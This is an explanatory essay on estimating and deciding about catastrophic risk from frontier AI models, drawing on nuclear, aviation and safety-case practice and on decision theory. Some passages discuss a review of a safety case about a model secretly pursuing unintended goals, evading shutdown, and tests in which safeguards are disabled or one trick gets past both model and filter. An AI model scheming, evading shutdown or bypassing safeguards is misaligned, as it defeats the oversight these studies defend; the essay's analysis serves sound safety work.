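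The historical record could also narrow the range. Murray, Barrett and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk so far. Turning that record into a figure with the rule of three requires knowing how many serious attempts there were. It also requires assuming that people with a new AI model will do no better than people did without it, which is what the assessment is meant to find out.

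All three ranges in the table include one in a thousand, the threshold in the release decision described earlier, so none of them settles that decision. If the threshold were one in 20, any of the three would settle it.

### What a randomised trial narrows

Better evidence about a single step would help, but is expensive to get. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled part of the work of producing a virus. One group could use the internet and language models, and the other only the internet. About four people (5.2 percent) in the group with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five (6.6 percent) in the other group.

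There were too few successes to show much about the effect of AI, so the researchers also pooled the results of the individual tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes both a reduction in success of about a quarter and an increase to more than two and a half times the rate without AI.

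The top of this interval is still 3.5 times the bottom. If a trial like this narrowed one of the five steps from a factor of 5 to a factor of 3.5, the product's range would shrink only from about 3,100 to about 2,200. On a logarithmic scale, the width of such an interval is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of participants, so about 600 novices would have reduced the factor from 3.5 to about 1.9. However, the participants used models from mid-2025, and a larger trial of those models would provide little evidence about newer ones.

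This is still far better evidence than a guess. Jackson and colleagues recommend such trials for checking parts of a risk model when nobody can check the whole. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but an AI risk model covers catastrophes that have not happened and that it is meant to help prevent.

### Scenarios that nobody wrote down

The five-step calculation covers only one way a catastrophe could happen, and others would add to the total risk. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop of 22 experts suggested that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on risk. A lower bound is not enough to show that a model is safe.

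Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, make this the central problem. They describe losses with a formula from insurance:

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ

Here *X*(*t*) is the total loss up to time *t*, *n* is the number of catastrophes by then, and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. To use the formula, an analyst must know roughly how often catastrophes occur and how large the losses could be, which requires some idea of what could go wrong. Suppose the only known scenario happens once in 50 years and costs $10 billion, for an average of $200 million a year. An overlooked scenario that happens once in 1,000 years and costs $1 trillion would add $1 billion a year. The assessment would then miss five-sixths of the expected loss, however carefully analysts had studied the known scenario.

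Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate their probabilities and costs. The two groups would repeat this regularly, so that events nobody had imagined become events that people have imagined but not yet seen. In their mathematical model, this gives better estimates than relying on past events alone. They also expect it to restrain exaggerated fears, because a story may turn out to be very unlikely once someone has to spell it out in detail.

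The proposal's precedent is an exercise under US terrorism insurance law. In 2024 officials asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium in Atlanta, with the street corner and wind speed specified. Insurers can do this because they know which buildings and workers they cover. But the officials did not ask how likely such an attack was. Underwriters who price an AI catastrophe would also have to estimate its probability, and they have no more records of such events than anyone else. The proposal is therefore more convincing as a way to find missing scenarios than as a way to assign probabilities to them.

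### Ranking safeguards without knowing the total

The workshop participants also doubted that more detail would always help. When data are poor, a very detailed model can seem more accurate than it is, even though small changes in its assumptions greatly change its results. Most models also describe a single attack against a fixed defence, although real attackers and defenders respond to each other.

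Some safeguards can be compared even when the overall risk is uncertain. In the five-step example, suppose one safeguard would cut the chance of getting past the model's filters by 80 percent, and another would cut the chance of success in the laboratory by 30 percent. The first would leave a fifth of the original risk and the second seven-tenths. The first is better whether the original risk was 0.00001 or 0.031, because the uncertain steps are the same in both calculations and cancel out.

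The ranking can fail if attackers switch to another route, or if each safeguard works against a different scenario. The calculation also doesn't show whether the better safeguard is worth its cost, since this depends on the size of the risk. But it does show how two models can give different estimates of yearly damage and still rank the same measure first. Jackson and colleagues see such agreement as a good sign, and suggest running several models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do. They would apply a higher standard to a model used to set a risk threshold than to one used to rank safeguards. Setting a threshold may require upper estimates of the risk.

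Numbers also make it easier to find the source of a disagreement. If one analyst puts the total at 0.0001 and another at 0.003, they can compare their estimates step by step, and may find that they differ mainly over laboratory work. They then know what kind of trial to run. If one calls the risk "low" and the other calls it "significant", they may not know whether they disagree. Murray, Barrett and colleagues add that a numerical forecast can be visibly wrong. If a model predicts ten times the usual damage from cyberattacks and the damage stays the same, the model needs to be revised.

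### Who fills in the numbers

A published estimate can still mislead if the person making it has an interest in the answer. Suppose a developer chooses 0.2 for each of the five steps and an outside critic chooses 0.3. All the figures are well within the agreed range, and none looks dishonest. But multiplying the developer's figures gives 0.00032, below the threshold of one in a thousand, while multiplying the critic's gives 0.0024, above it.

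This is a serious objection to letting a developer calculate its own risk and act on the result. Jackson and colleagues want independent bodies to check the models, and say that an organisation should not both provide services to a developer and audit it. Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with thresholds set in advance. An auditor can catch a missing step or an unjustified figure, but will have more trouble objecting to an estimate of 0.2 when the evidence is consistent with anything from 0.1 to 0.5.

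Touzet and colleagues also found that none of the five industries they studied relies on probabilities alone. Nuclear regulators, for example, impose design rules as well.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is an explicit limit on how much risk is acceptable. It might cap the added probability that criminals will use a model to cause a certain amount of damage, or the total risk from everything one developer does in a month. People outside the company can debate such a limit without understanding the model because it concerns harm rather than test scores. A *capability threshold* is a level of model ability that triggers specified safeguards or a halt. It is easier to test but doesn't directly measure how much harm will follow.

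In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, but that estimates of AI risk are not yet reliable enough to determine whether a developer may release a model. They therefore recommend that developers use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for their decisions. Risk thresholds could play a more direct part if the estimates improve. They think regulators should ultimately set risk thresholds.

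This removes the temptation to adjust a risk estimate just before a release, because the developer has already done the calculation and now only has to test the model. But the uncertainty remains. In the five-step example, the third step, whether the model's help is good enough, can stand for its capability, with the risk threshold still at one in a thousand. If the other four steps each have a probability of 0.5, their product is 0.0625, and the probability of the third step must stay below 0.016. If they each have a probability of 0.1, their product is 0.0001, and the total stays under the threshold even if the model's help is certain to be good enough. The same risk threshold can therefore imply a very strict capability threshold or none at all, and whoever sets the capability threshold has to decide which possibility to guard against.

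## What do safety regulators accept in place of a failure probability?

Regulators have often had to approve reactors, aircraft software and oil platforms without a credible estimate of how likely the worst accidents were. Nuclear regulators make designers assume that certain accidents will happen and show that the plant survives them. Aviation authorities examine how carefully a manufacturer developed its software. British regulators ask an operator to argue that its installation is safe.

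### Nuclear plants and assumed accidents

Nuclear regulators began with *deterministic* rules. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2024) defines these as rules that assess safety without considering how probable or frequent an event is.

Nuclear regulators start from *design-basis accidents*, the accidents that a plant must be able to withstand. In the US, the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* cover the loss of coolant through a broken pipe, up to a complete break of the largest pipe in the reactor's cooling system. The applicant assumes that the pipe has broken and calculates what happens next, without estimating how often such a pipe will break.

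The applicant must also assume that part of the safety equipment fails. Under the *single-failure criterion*, a safety system has to work even if any one of its components fails. If one pump is enough to cool the core, the plant needs at least two emergency pumps to meet this criterion. The applicant must then show by calculation that the plant stays within fixed limits. For example, the metal tubes around the fuel must stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C).

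One event that disables several components also counts as a single failure. Two pumps in the same basement would therefore fail the test if a flood could disable both, but only if someone has considered the possibility of a flood. The criteria date from 1971, and the August 2026 text still lists the simultaneous failure of duplicate parts in protection systems as needing more work.

Because the list of accidents may be incomplete, regulators also require *defence in depth*, which means several layers of protection, so that if one fails, a later one can make up for it. Definitions collected by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) mention the containment building, a site away from large populations, and emergency planning.

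Deterministic rules still contain judgements about likelihood, mostly in the choice of which accidents to plan for. The General Design Criteria require designers to consider the worst earthquake, flood or tsunami on record for the area, and to add a margin because the records are short and inaccurate. Designers may leave out some effects of a pipe rupture, such as the broken pipe whipping around, if an approved analysis shows that the rupture is extremely improbable. Somebody has to decide how much margin is enough and what counts as extremely improbable.

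In 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. The single-failure criterion did not cover this combination of mechanical and human failures, but defence in depth worked, because the containment building kept nearly all the radioactivity inside.

The design basis for Fukushima Daiichi assumed a tsunami of about 6 metres, but the one that struck in 2011 was about 14 metres high. Spare generators gave little protection because the same wave flooded nearly all of them, and three reactors melted down. In 2008 the operator had calculated, correctly enough, that a wave of up to 15.7 metres could reach the site, but it wrongly judged such a wave too unlikely to plan for and asked for more study before acting.

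The NRC added PRA to its deterministic rules without replacing them. Its 1995 policy, quoted in NRC (1999), was to use PRA more widely to complement those rules and support defence in depth. In 2005 the NRC's advisory committee agreed with NRC staff that it was too early to choose a risk-informed alternative to the single-failure criterion. In March 2026 the NRC issued Part 53, a licensing route that uses risk analyses to give designers more flexibility (NRC, 2026). *Navigating Nuclear* (K&L Gates, 2026) describes it as a voluntary alternative to the existing routes.

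Part 53 keeps defence in depth to protect against errors in the safety analysis. Its section on *Defense in depth* (2026) requires measures that compensate for gaps in knowledge and modelling. For accidents other than design-basis accidents, the analysis may not rely on a single design feature, human action or procedure, "no matter how robust".

### Aircraft software and the way it was developed

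Aviation regulators do have a numerical target. Each kind of failure that would bring down an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The regulators derived this from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of them caused by faults in the aircraft's systems. That gave a limit of one in ten million hours for all such faults combined, which the regulators divided among an assumed hundred kinds of catastrophic failure.

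The target applies to failures of the aircraft's systems. Engineers can put a measured failure rate for a valve or a generator into the calculation, but Butler and Finelli showed that testing cannot establish a rate that low for software. Authorities therefore judge software by how rigorously the manufacturer developed it.

Under the standard DO-178C, the manufacturer first assesses how bad the consequences of a software failure would be. Software that could cause a catastrophe gets level A, the strictest of five *assurance levels*, and software with no effect on safety gets level E. Level A has 71 objectives and level D has 26. At level A, the manufacturer must trace every requirement to the code and its tests, have independent people check much of the work, and show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. The authority approves the software if the manufacturer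 has met the objectives for its level.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of approval an indirect probabilistic assessment, because compliance with a standard replaces showing that a probability is low. But DO-178C assigns no failure rate to its levels. The authority assumes that stricter development makes dangerous faults rare enough, which is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect at probabilities as low as one in a billion.

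The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, and many later airliners use computers to relay the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. Investigators have rarely, if ever, traced a fatal crash to code that departed from its requirements. But by the rule of three, even 300 million flight hours without such a crash would only give an upper bound of one crash per hundred million hours, ten times the target.

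The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, show that rigorous coding cannot make up for a wrong assumption about how people will behave. Software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor reported that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. The code did what its requirements specified. Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below "catastrophic", partly because it wrongly assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds.

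### The British safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The operator makes the argument, and the regulator decides whether to accept it. Britain formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Offshore operators have had to write them since 1992, following a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform that killed 167 people.

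British law requires operators to reduce risk *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). An operator must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fire on a platform would cost £200 million and that a £3 million barrier would cut its probability over the platform's life from 2 percent to 1 percent. The barrier would save £2 million on average and cost 1.5 times as much, so the operator should install it. If the barrier instead cut the probability from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, it would save £20,000 on average and cost 150 times as much, so the operator could refuse.

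The answer therefore depends on the probability of a fire. Operators can often avoid the calculation by following established good practice, but there is little such practice for advanced AI.

Feakins and colleagues suggest that ALARP also helps when the severity of a possible harm, such as human extinction, seems infinite. An ordinary risk calculation would then give an infinite risk however small the probability. But ALARP has the same difficulty, because no finite cost is out of proportion to an infinite loss. A developer would have to take any step that lowered the probability at all, including withholding the model. Developers can use ALARP in such cases only after someone has put a limit on the loss.

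A safety case gives critics something specific to challenge. Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite an outside review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system. A participant credited the finding partly to the reviewers' lack of a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft failed for the opposite reason. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, when they were supposed to test that assumption. They had left more than 40 percent of the hazards open.

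### A small safety case for an AI model

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, proposed that AI developers and regulators adopt the method. Barrett, Fox and colleagues examined a safety case about cyberattacks, which looks like this in simplified form, with illustrative evidence:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Deploying the model does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk |
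| First sub-claim | The model would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks, even without safeguards |
| Evidence | The model fails a set of hacking tasks |
| Second sub-claim | The model poses no risk of new kinds of attack |
| Evidence | In drills, staff detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days |
| Defeater | Staff might not follow the emergency procedure in a real attack |

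A *defeater* is a reason to doubt part of the argument. This one applies to the step from the drills to real emergencies. Until the developer refutes it, or assesses the remaining doubt and explicitly accepts it, neither the second sub-claim nor the top claim has support.

Even if the developer answers every defeater it knows of, an executive will still want to know how confident to be in the whole safety case. Barrett, Fox and colleagues looked at the part about the seven-day shutdown, which rests on three steps: detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within five, and taking the model offline within one more. This small part has seven components that need a probability. Three concern the evidence for the steps, three concern its relevance, and one concerns whether the steps together are enough.

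If the seven components are independent and each has probability *p* of being right, confidence in the whole is *p*⁷. To reach 95 percent, *p* must be about 0.993. A second method adds up the doubts, which are the chances that each component is wrong. Seven doubts of 0.7 percent total about 5 percent, so the two methods give almost the same answer. Barrett, Fox and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but the second does not need it, because the chance that at least one component is wrong cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances.

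They doubted that anyone could justify 99.3 percent confidence in claims about future attackers and emergency teams. With lower illustrative figures, including 60 percent for detection within a day, multiplying the confidences gave an overall confidence of 20 percent, and adding the doubts gave zero confidence. A full case has many more components, and multiplying a hundred of them at 99.3 percent each would give about 50 percent.

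The method itself is partly responsible for these low results. A more thorough case has more steps, so its calculated confidence falls even if the extra steps make the reasoning better. Analysts may correct for this by hand, but then the result depends on the size of the correction they choose. To make the inputs more reproducible, Barrett, Fox and colleagues had language models act as the experts, as SaferAI also did, but reproducible estimates can still be wrong.

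Confidence in a safety argument is also different from the probability the argument claims. Suppose a developer is 95 percent confident in an argument that the chance of catastrophe is one in a million, and that the chance would be one in a thousand if the argument were wrong. The overall probability is then about one in 20,000, roughly fifty times the claimed figure. For the most severe harms, doubt about the argument can therefore matter more than the probability it claims.

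The developer also cannot test for attacks that nobody has imagined, so it relies on monitoring after release. If it doubts that the monitoring is fast enough, it has to assess the risk of an attack slipping through, which requires knowing something about the attack. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm that nobody foresaw.

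### What safety engineers object to

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the practice behind it. These AI researchers justify the method by its use in other safety-critical industries, but that record gives little support if developers leave out the techniques those industries relied on.

Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI safety cases usually begin when a model is finished. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its design, and a test flight without a crash is only one part of the evidence. Similarly, a safety case for a model should cover its training data, architecture, testing, and use until the developer retires it. Otherwise it shows only that the developer looked for problems and found none. Feakins and colleagues fear "paper safety", documents that confirm a decision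 somebody has already made.

They also object that the original version of the cyber case gives evidence for the claim about new attacks but no argument that the evidence is enough. This gap is substantial because even a perfect seven-day shutdown would remove the risk only if a new kind of attack could do no serious damage in a week.

An outside review of a real safety case found similar problems. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a model would need both basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans, and tests suggested that Gemini lacked these abilities. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months reviewing the argument,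 with little access to the company.

They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make a release decision or had written it as research. The case did not define "severe harm", and it covered "internal deployment" without saying whether this meant one team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind had listed defeaters itself but neither quantified the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

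The reviewers also disputed that severe harm would require exceptional stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. The update needed no stealth because it went through a trusted channel. This is a good counterexample, although it was an accident and the safety case was about deliberate harm. Their other example, faulty trading software that cost the firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, is weaker because the loss is below their own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

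The reviewers found that the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. They did not publish numerical estimates of the strength of the evidence, because the necessary probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped. They praised DeepMind for publishing a clear argument, which allowed a much fuller critique.

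### How far the answer can be checked

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed sorting decisions by how far an evaluator can check the answer in time to use it.

| The system | What an evaluator can check |
|---|---|
| Exists, and people can test it directly | The answer, against the system itself |
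| Exists, but nobody can test it exhaustively | Part of the answer |
| Does not exist yet, but is of a known kind | Whether the argument fits precedent and accepted theory |
| Is unprecedented in kind | Only the reasoning and the process that produced agreement on it |

A reactor that has not yet been built belongs in the third row. Regulators can license it because they know how earlier reactors behaved and have mature theories of heat, metal and radiation. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues put superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, in the fourth row. A finished AI model will usually belong in the second row, since people can run it but cannot test it in every use.

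For the lower rows, they advise changing the system or deploying it gradually so that evaluators can check more of the answer. They tried this on an imaginary robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for its products. After working through the case, they proposed more controls on the agent and a more limited decision. They also devised tests of whether an executive understands the argument for a decision, but did not try them on anyone.

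Gradual deployment helps most when failures start small. A company that gives a coding agent to ten engineers can find the agent's bad changes before they reach customers. A developer that gives a model to ten laboratories will learn much less about whether a determined attacker could use it to make a pathogen, because perhaps none of the laboratories will try. The same model can therefore belong in the second row for one harm and in a much lower row for another.

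### A single-failure test for an AI model

All of these methods rely to some extent on expert judgements of likelihood, but they differ in how many of those judgements are left until the decision is made. A confidence figure for a safety case is a collection of such judgements. With the single-failure criterion, experts make most of them earlier, when they choose which accidents to consider, and engineers can check the rest.

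A regulator could use a similar test for AI, for example by requiring that no single safeguard failure lets a novice get serious help with a biological weapon. Testers would switch off the filter that screens requests and see whether the model still refused. They would then restore the filter and replace the model with a version trained not to refuse, to see whether the filter blocked the requests. The test assumes that a safeguard has failed, so nobody would have to estimate how often it fails. If the filter were a copy of the same model, one trick might get past both. Under the nuclear definition, this would be a single failure, and the design would not pass.

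The regulator would still have to decide how skilled and patient the testers should be, which is like deciding how high a wave a nuclear plant must withstand. It could make that decision in public before testing begins, as Levy and Perl propose for the acceptable failure rate.

An AI regulator would have less experience to draw on than nuclear and aviation regulators, who revised their rules after Three Mile Island, Fukushima and the 737 MAX crashes. To correct its assumptions before a catastrophe, it would need developers to report near misses, including attacks that got past one safeguard before another stopped them.

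## Which decision criteria work without probabilities?

A regulator who assumes that a safeguard has failed can judge a design without estimating how often safeguards fail. Decision theorists have more general criteria that also don't require an agreed failure probability. Some use no probabilities, and others use a range of probabilities.

### What dominance leaves open

Suppose a model is harmless, has a minor flaw, or has a catastrophic flaw, and its developer doesn't know which. The invented payoffs below measure the total benefit or harm to society compared with withholding the model.

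| Option | Harmless | Minor flaw | Catastrophic flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 | 20 | −1,000 |
| Staged release | 70 | 50 | −80 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Staged release does better than full release if the model has a minor flaw, because the developer can fix the flaw before most people have the model. If the flaw is catastrophic, staged release still does harm, but the developer stops it early.

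Write *w*(*c*, *s*) for the payoff of option *c* in state *s*. Option *d* *dominates* option *c* if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one:

*w*(*d*, *s*) ≥ *w*(*c*, *s*) for every *s*, and *w*(*d*, *s*) > *w*(*c*, *s*) for some *s*

Dominitz and Manski note a near consensus that decision makers should drop dominated options. For example, full release would dominate a careless version with payoffs of 95, 10 and −1,000. But each option in the table is the best one in some state, so dominance eliminates nothing. This is normal; the statistician Thomas Ferguson wrote that situations with a best decision rule are "rare and uninteresting".

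Dominance also depends on which states the developer lists. If the developer leaves out the catastrophic flaw, staged release does better than withholding in both remaining states, so the dominance principle, which hardly anyone disputes, rules out withholding. Dominitz and Manski warn that listing too few states can make a reasonable option look dominated.

### Maximin and the flight to Chicago

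The statistician Abraham Wald studied the *maximin* criterion, which compares options by their worst outcomes:

choose *c* to maximise min*ₛ* *w*(*c*, *s*)

The worst outcomes in the table are −1,000 for full release, −80 for staged release and 0 for withholding, so a developer who follows maximin withholds the model. Because maximin requires only a ranking of outcomes, people who disagree about whether a catastrophe after staged release should be scored −8 or −8,000 still get the same answer.

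The economist John Harsanyi made the best-known objection to maximin, which the philosopher John Rawls had used to derive principles of justice. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), Harsanyi supposes that you live in New York and can have either a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago that requires you to fly there. The worst that can happen if you take the Chicago job is that you die in a plane crash, which is worse than being stuck in a poor job in New York. Maximin therefore requires you to stay in New York, however safe the flight is and however much you want to go, and by the same reasoning you could never cross a street.

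Harsanyi's underlying objection is that maximin violates *continuity*. A bad outcome should matter less to the choice as it becomes less likely, but under maximin it matters just as much until it is impossible. A developer who follows maximin would withhold the model even if everyone agreed that the chance of a catastrophic flaw was below one in a billion, and even if a harmless model would do a million times more good.

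A defender of maximin can answer that air travel has accident records, so the traveller doesn't need a criterion for cases without probabilities. This answer only partly succeeds, because experts who can't agree whether the chance of a catastrophic flaw is 1 percent or 20 percent may still agree that one in a billion is too low, and maximin makes no use of that agreement.

Harsanyi accepted that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but he argued that it does so only when maximising expected utility would lead to decisions about as good. If the minor flaw has a probability of 0.1, withholding has the highest expected payoff only when the probability of a catastrophic flaw is above about 0.45. On Harsanyi's view, anyone who calls withholding reasonable here should be prepared to defend a probability near that figure.

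Some decision theorists are willing to give up continuity. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes that an AI system should give shutdown instructions absolute priority over its task, so that no amount of success at the task could make up for evading one. This works partly because the system can detect whether it has received such an instruction. Giving absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe would be much less practical, because nearly every release has some chance of causing one.

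The choice also depends on the assumption that withholding scores zero in every state. Withholding could lead to a loss if, for example, there were an epidemic that the model would have helped to stop. If that loss exceeded 80 units, staged release would have the least bad worst outcome.

### Minimax regret and the list of options

Savage reviewed Wald's book in 1951 and objected to its pessimism. He suggested comparing each payoff with the best one available in the same state. The shortfall is the *regret*:

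*R*(*c*, *s*) = max*_d_* *w*(*d*, *s*) − *w*(*c*, *s*)

*Minimax regret* selects the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Option | Harmless | Minor flaw | Catastrophic flaw | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0 | 30 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Staged release | 30 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Withholding | 100 | 50 | 0 | 100 |

Minimax regret selects staged release. Unlike maximin, it counts the benefits lost by withholding a harmless model, here 100 units. Dominitz and Manski find the criterion appealing because an option's largest regret is the furthest it could fall short of the best choice, whatever the true state.

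The standard objection is *menu dependence*. Suppose a new law forbids full release. The best available payoffs in the three states are now 70, 50 and 0. The largest regret for staged release is still 80, but for withholding it falls from 100 to 70, so the developer now withholds the model. The law removed an option the developer would not have chosen, yet it reversed the choice between the other two. Withholding beats each of the other options in a two-way comparison and loses only when all three are available. An executive who wants staged release could therefore get it by keeping an option such as full release on the list, even if nobody intends to choose it.

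One reply is that regret measures missed opportunities, which depend on what options were available. Someone who withholds a harmless model gives up 100 units if full release was allowed and only 70 if it wasn't. This explains why the regret figures change, but it is hard to see why removing full release should make staged release less attractive than withholding. A regulator could at least prevent manipulation by fixing the list of options before anyone sees the test results, though the answer would still depend on which options the regulator counted as available.

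Minimax regret also requires more exact payoffs than maximin does. If a catastrophe under staged release caused a loss of 101 units instead of 80, or if full release of a harmless model were worth 79 instead of 100, the developer would withhold the model. People who could not agree on a probability have to agree on how much benefit offsets a given harm, and under deep uncertainty they may not.

### A weight for optimism

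The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between the best and worst cases. The decision maker chooses a weight α between 0 and 1 and scores each option as

α × (best payoff) + (1 − α) × (worst payoff)

Full release scores 1,100α − 1,000, staged release scores 150α − 80, and withholding scores 0. Withholding scores highest when α is below about 0.53, staged release when α is between about 0.53 and 0.97, and full release when α is above about 0.97.

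The weight in *Hurwicz's criterion* expresses an attitude, not a belief about how likely the best case is. Two people with the same evidence can therefore choose different weights, and neither can show that the other is wrong. The criterion also uses only the best and worst payoffs of each option, so the payoff of staged release with a minor flaw could fall from 50 to −79 without changing any score. Stating the weight can still be useful, because a developer who wants full release would have to defend putting 97 percent of the weight on the best case.

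The *Laplace criterion* treats every state as equally likely, so its result depends on how the analyst divides the states. The average payoffs are about −293 for full release, 13 for staged release and 0 for withholding, so staged release ranks first. If the analyst splits the catastrophic column into a biological catastrophe and a cyber catastrophe with the same payoffs, the average for staged release drops to −10 and withholding ranks first. The split raises the probability assigned to catastrophe from one third to one half, even though nothing about the model has changed.

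### A range of probabilities

Experts who disagree about the exact probability may still accept a range. Keep the probability of a minor flaw at 0.1 and let *p* be the probability of a catastrophic flaw, which leaves 0.9 − *p* for a harmless model. The expected payoffs are:

- full release: 100(0.9 − *p*) + 20(0.1) − 1,000*p* = 92 − 1,100*p*
- staged release: 70(0.9 − *p*) + 50(0.1) − 80*p* = 68 − 150*p*
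- withholding: 0

Full release has the highest expected payoff when *p* is below about 0.025, staged release when it is between about 0.025 and 0.45, and withholding when it is higher.

*Maxmin expected utility* applies maximin to these expected payoffs. The decision maker finds each option's lowest expected payoff over the accepted range and chooses the option for which it is highest:

choose *c* to maximise min*ₚ* *E*ₚ[*w*(*c*, *s*)]

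Suppose everyone accepts that *p* is between 0.001 and 0.2. Expected payoffs are lowest at 0.2, except for withholding, which is always 0. These minimums are −128, 38 and 0, so the choice is staged release. If the upper limit is 0.5, they are −458, −7 and 0, and the choice is withholding. If nobody can rule out any probabilities, the criterion becomes ordinary maximin.

This removes much of Harsanyi's objection, since a catastrophe that everyone considers extremely unlikely no longer determines the choice. But somebody has to set the limits of the range, and evidence too poor to support a single probability may not support those limits either. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, object that maxmin expected utility gives too much weight to the most extreme probability. In the release example, raising the upper limit from 0.45 to 0.46 changes the choice from staged release to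 withholding, so a single pessimist could decide the outcome. But the exact limit matters only if serious estimates fall on both sides of 0.45.

Minimax regret is less sensitive than maxmin expected utility to the top of the probability range. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, describe a doctor who must choose between monitoring a patient and treating them aggressively, knowing only bounds on the probability of illness. If treatment fully neutralises the disease, a doctor who minimises the largest regret treats the patient when the middle of the range is above the break-even probability, at which the two options are equally good. The same calculation applies to a choice between staged release and withholding. With a range from 0.001 to 0.5, the middle is about 0.25, which is below the break-even probability of 0.45, so minimax regret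 leads to staged release, while maxmin expected utility leads to withholding.

Another approach is to keep only the options that Levi called *E-admissible*. An option is E-admissible if, for at least one probability in the range, no other option has a higher expected payoff. With a range from 0.001 to 0.2, full release and staged release are E-admissible and withholding is not. If the range extends up to 0.5, all three are. Raising the lower limit from 0.001 to 0.03 rules out full release.

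A more permissive rule drops an option only if one particular alternative has a higher expected payoff throughout the range. Suppose the developer could also release the model only to paying customers, with payoffs of 80, 30 and −370, which give an expected payoff of 75 − 450*p*. Full release beats this option when *p* is below about 0.026, and staged release beats it when *p* is above about 0.023. At least one of them is better at any given *p*, so the option is not E-admissible. But neither alone is better throughout the range, so the permissive rule keeps it.

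Mogensen and Thorstad object that E-admissibility can make an option permissible because of a single probability, even when most of the others count against it. Full release is permissible only because *p* might be below 0.025, while the accepted range extends to 0.2. A defender can reply that if the evidence doesn't rule out a probability, it doesn't rule out acting on it either. That defence is reasonable for someone risking her own money, but much weaker for a developer who exposes other people to the risk, because the developer could pick whichever accepted probability suits its plans. Seamus Bradley, who discusses both rules in a thesis on scientific uncertainty, concludes that decisions under uncertainty this severe are inevitably difficult.

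### Good enough in the widest range of cases

*What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) recommends *robust satisficing*, in which decision makers first ask what outcome would be good enough, then look for the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances.

Suppose the developer would be satisfied with an expected payoff of 40. Full release achieves this if *p* is no higher than about 0.047, and staged release if *p* is no higher than about 0.187, while withholding never does. Staged release is therefore the most robust way to reach the target. If the target is 66, full release reaches it up to a *p* of about 0.024 and staged release only up to about 0.013. Full release is then the most robust option, so an ambitious target can justify a reckless choice. If the target is zero and *p* could be as high as 0.5, withholding is the most robust option because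 it is the only one that meets the target over the whole range.

Analysts at RAND developed a method called Robust Decision Making around this idea. Mogensen and Thorstad describe an application by Robalino and Lempert, who compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean technology, and both together. They used a computer model of energy decisions by many different consumers and firms. The assumptions could be combined in too many ways to examine them all, so they used a search program to select 1,611 plausible combinations. They then varied the five assumptions that mattered most and calculated each policy's regret in every case. They found that the tax and subsidy together could beat the tax alone if people's preferences differed and if either the technology became cheaper with scale or people learned about it by using it. Policymakers could then discuss whether those conditions were likely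 to hold.

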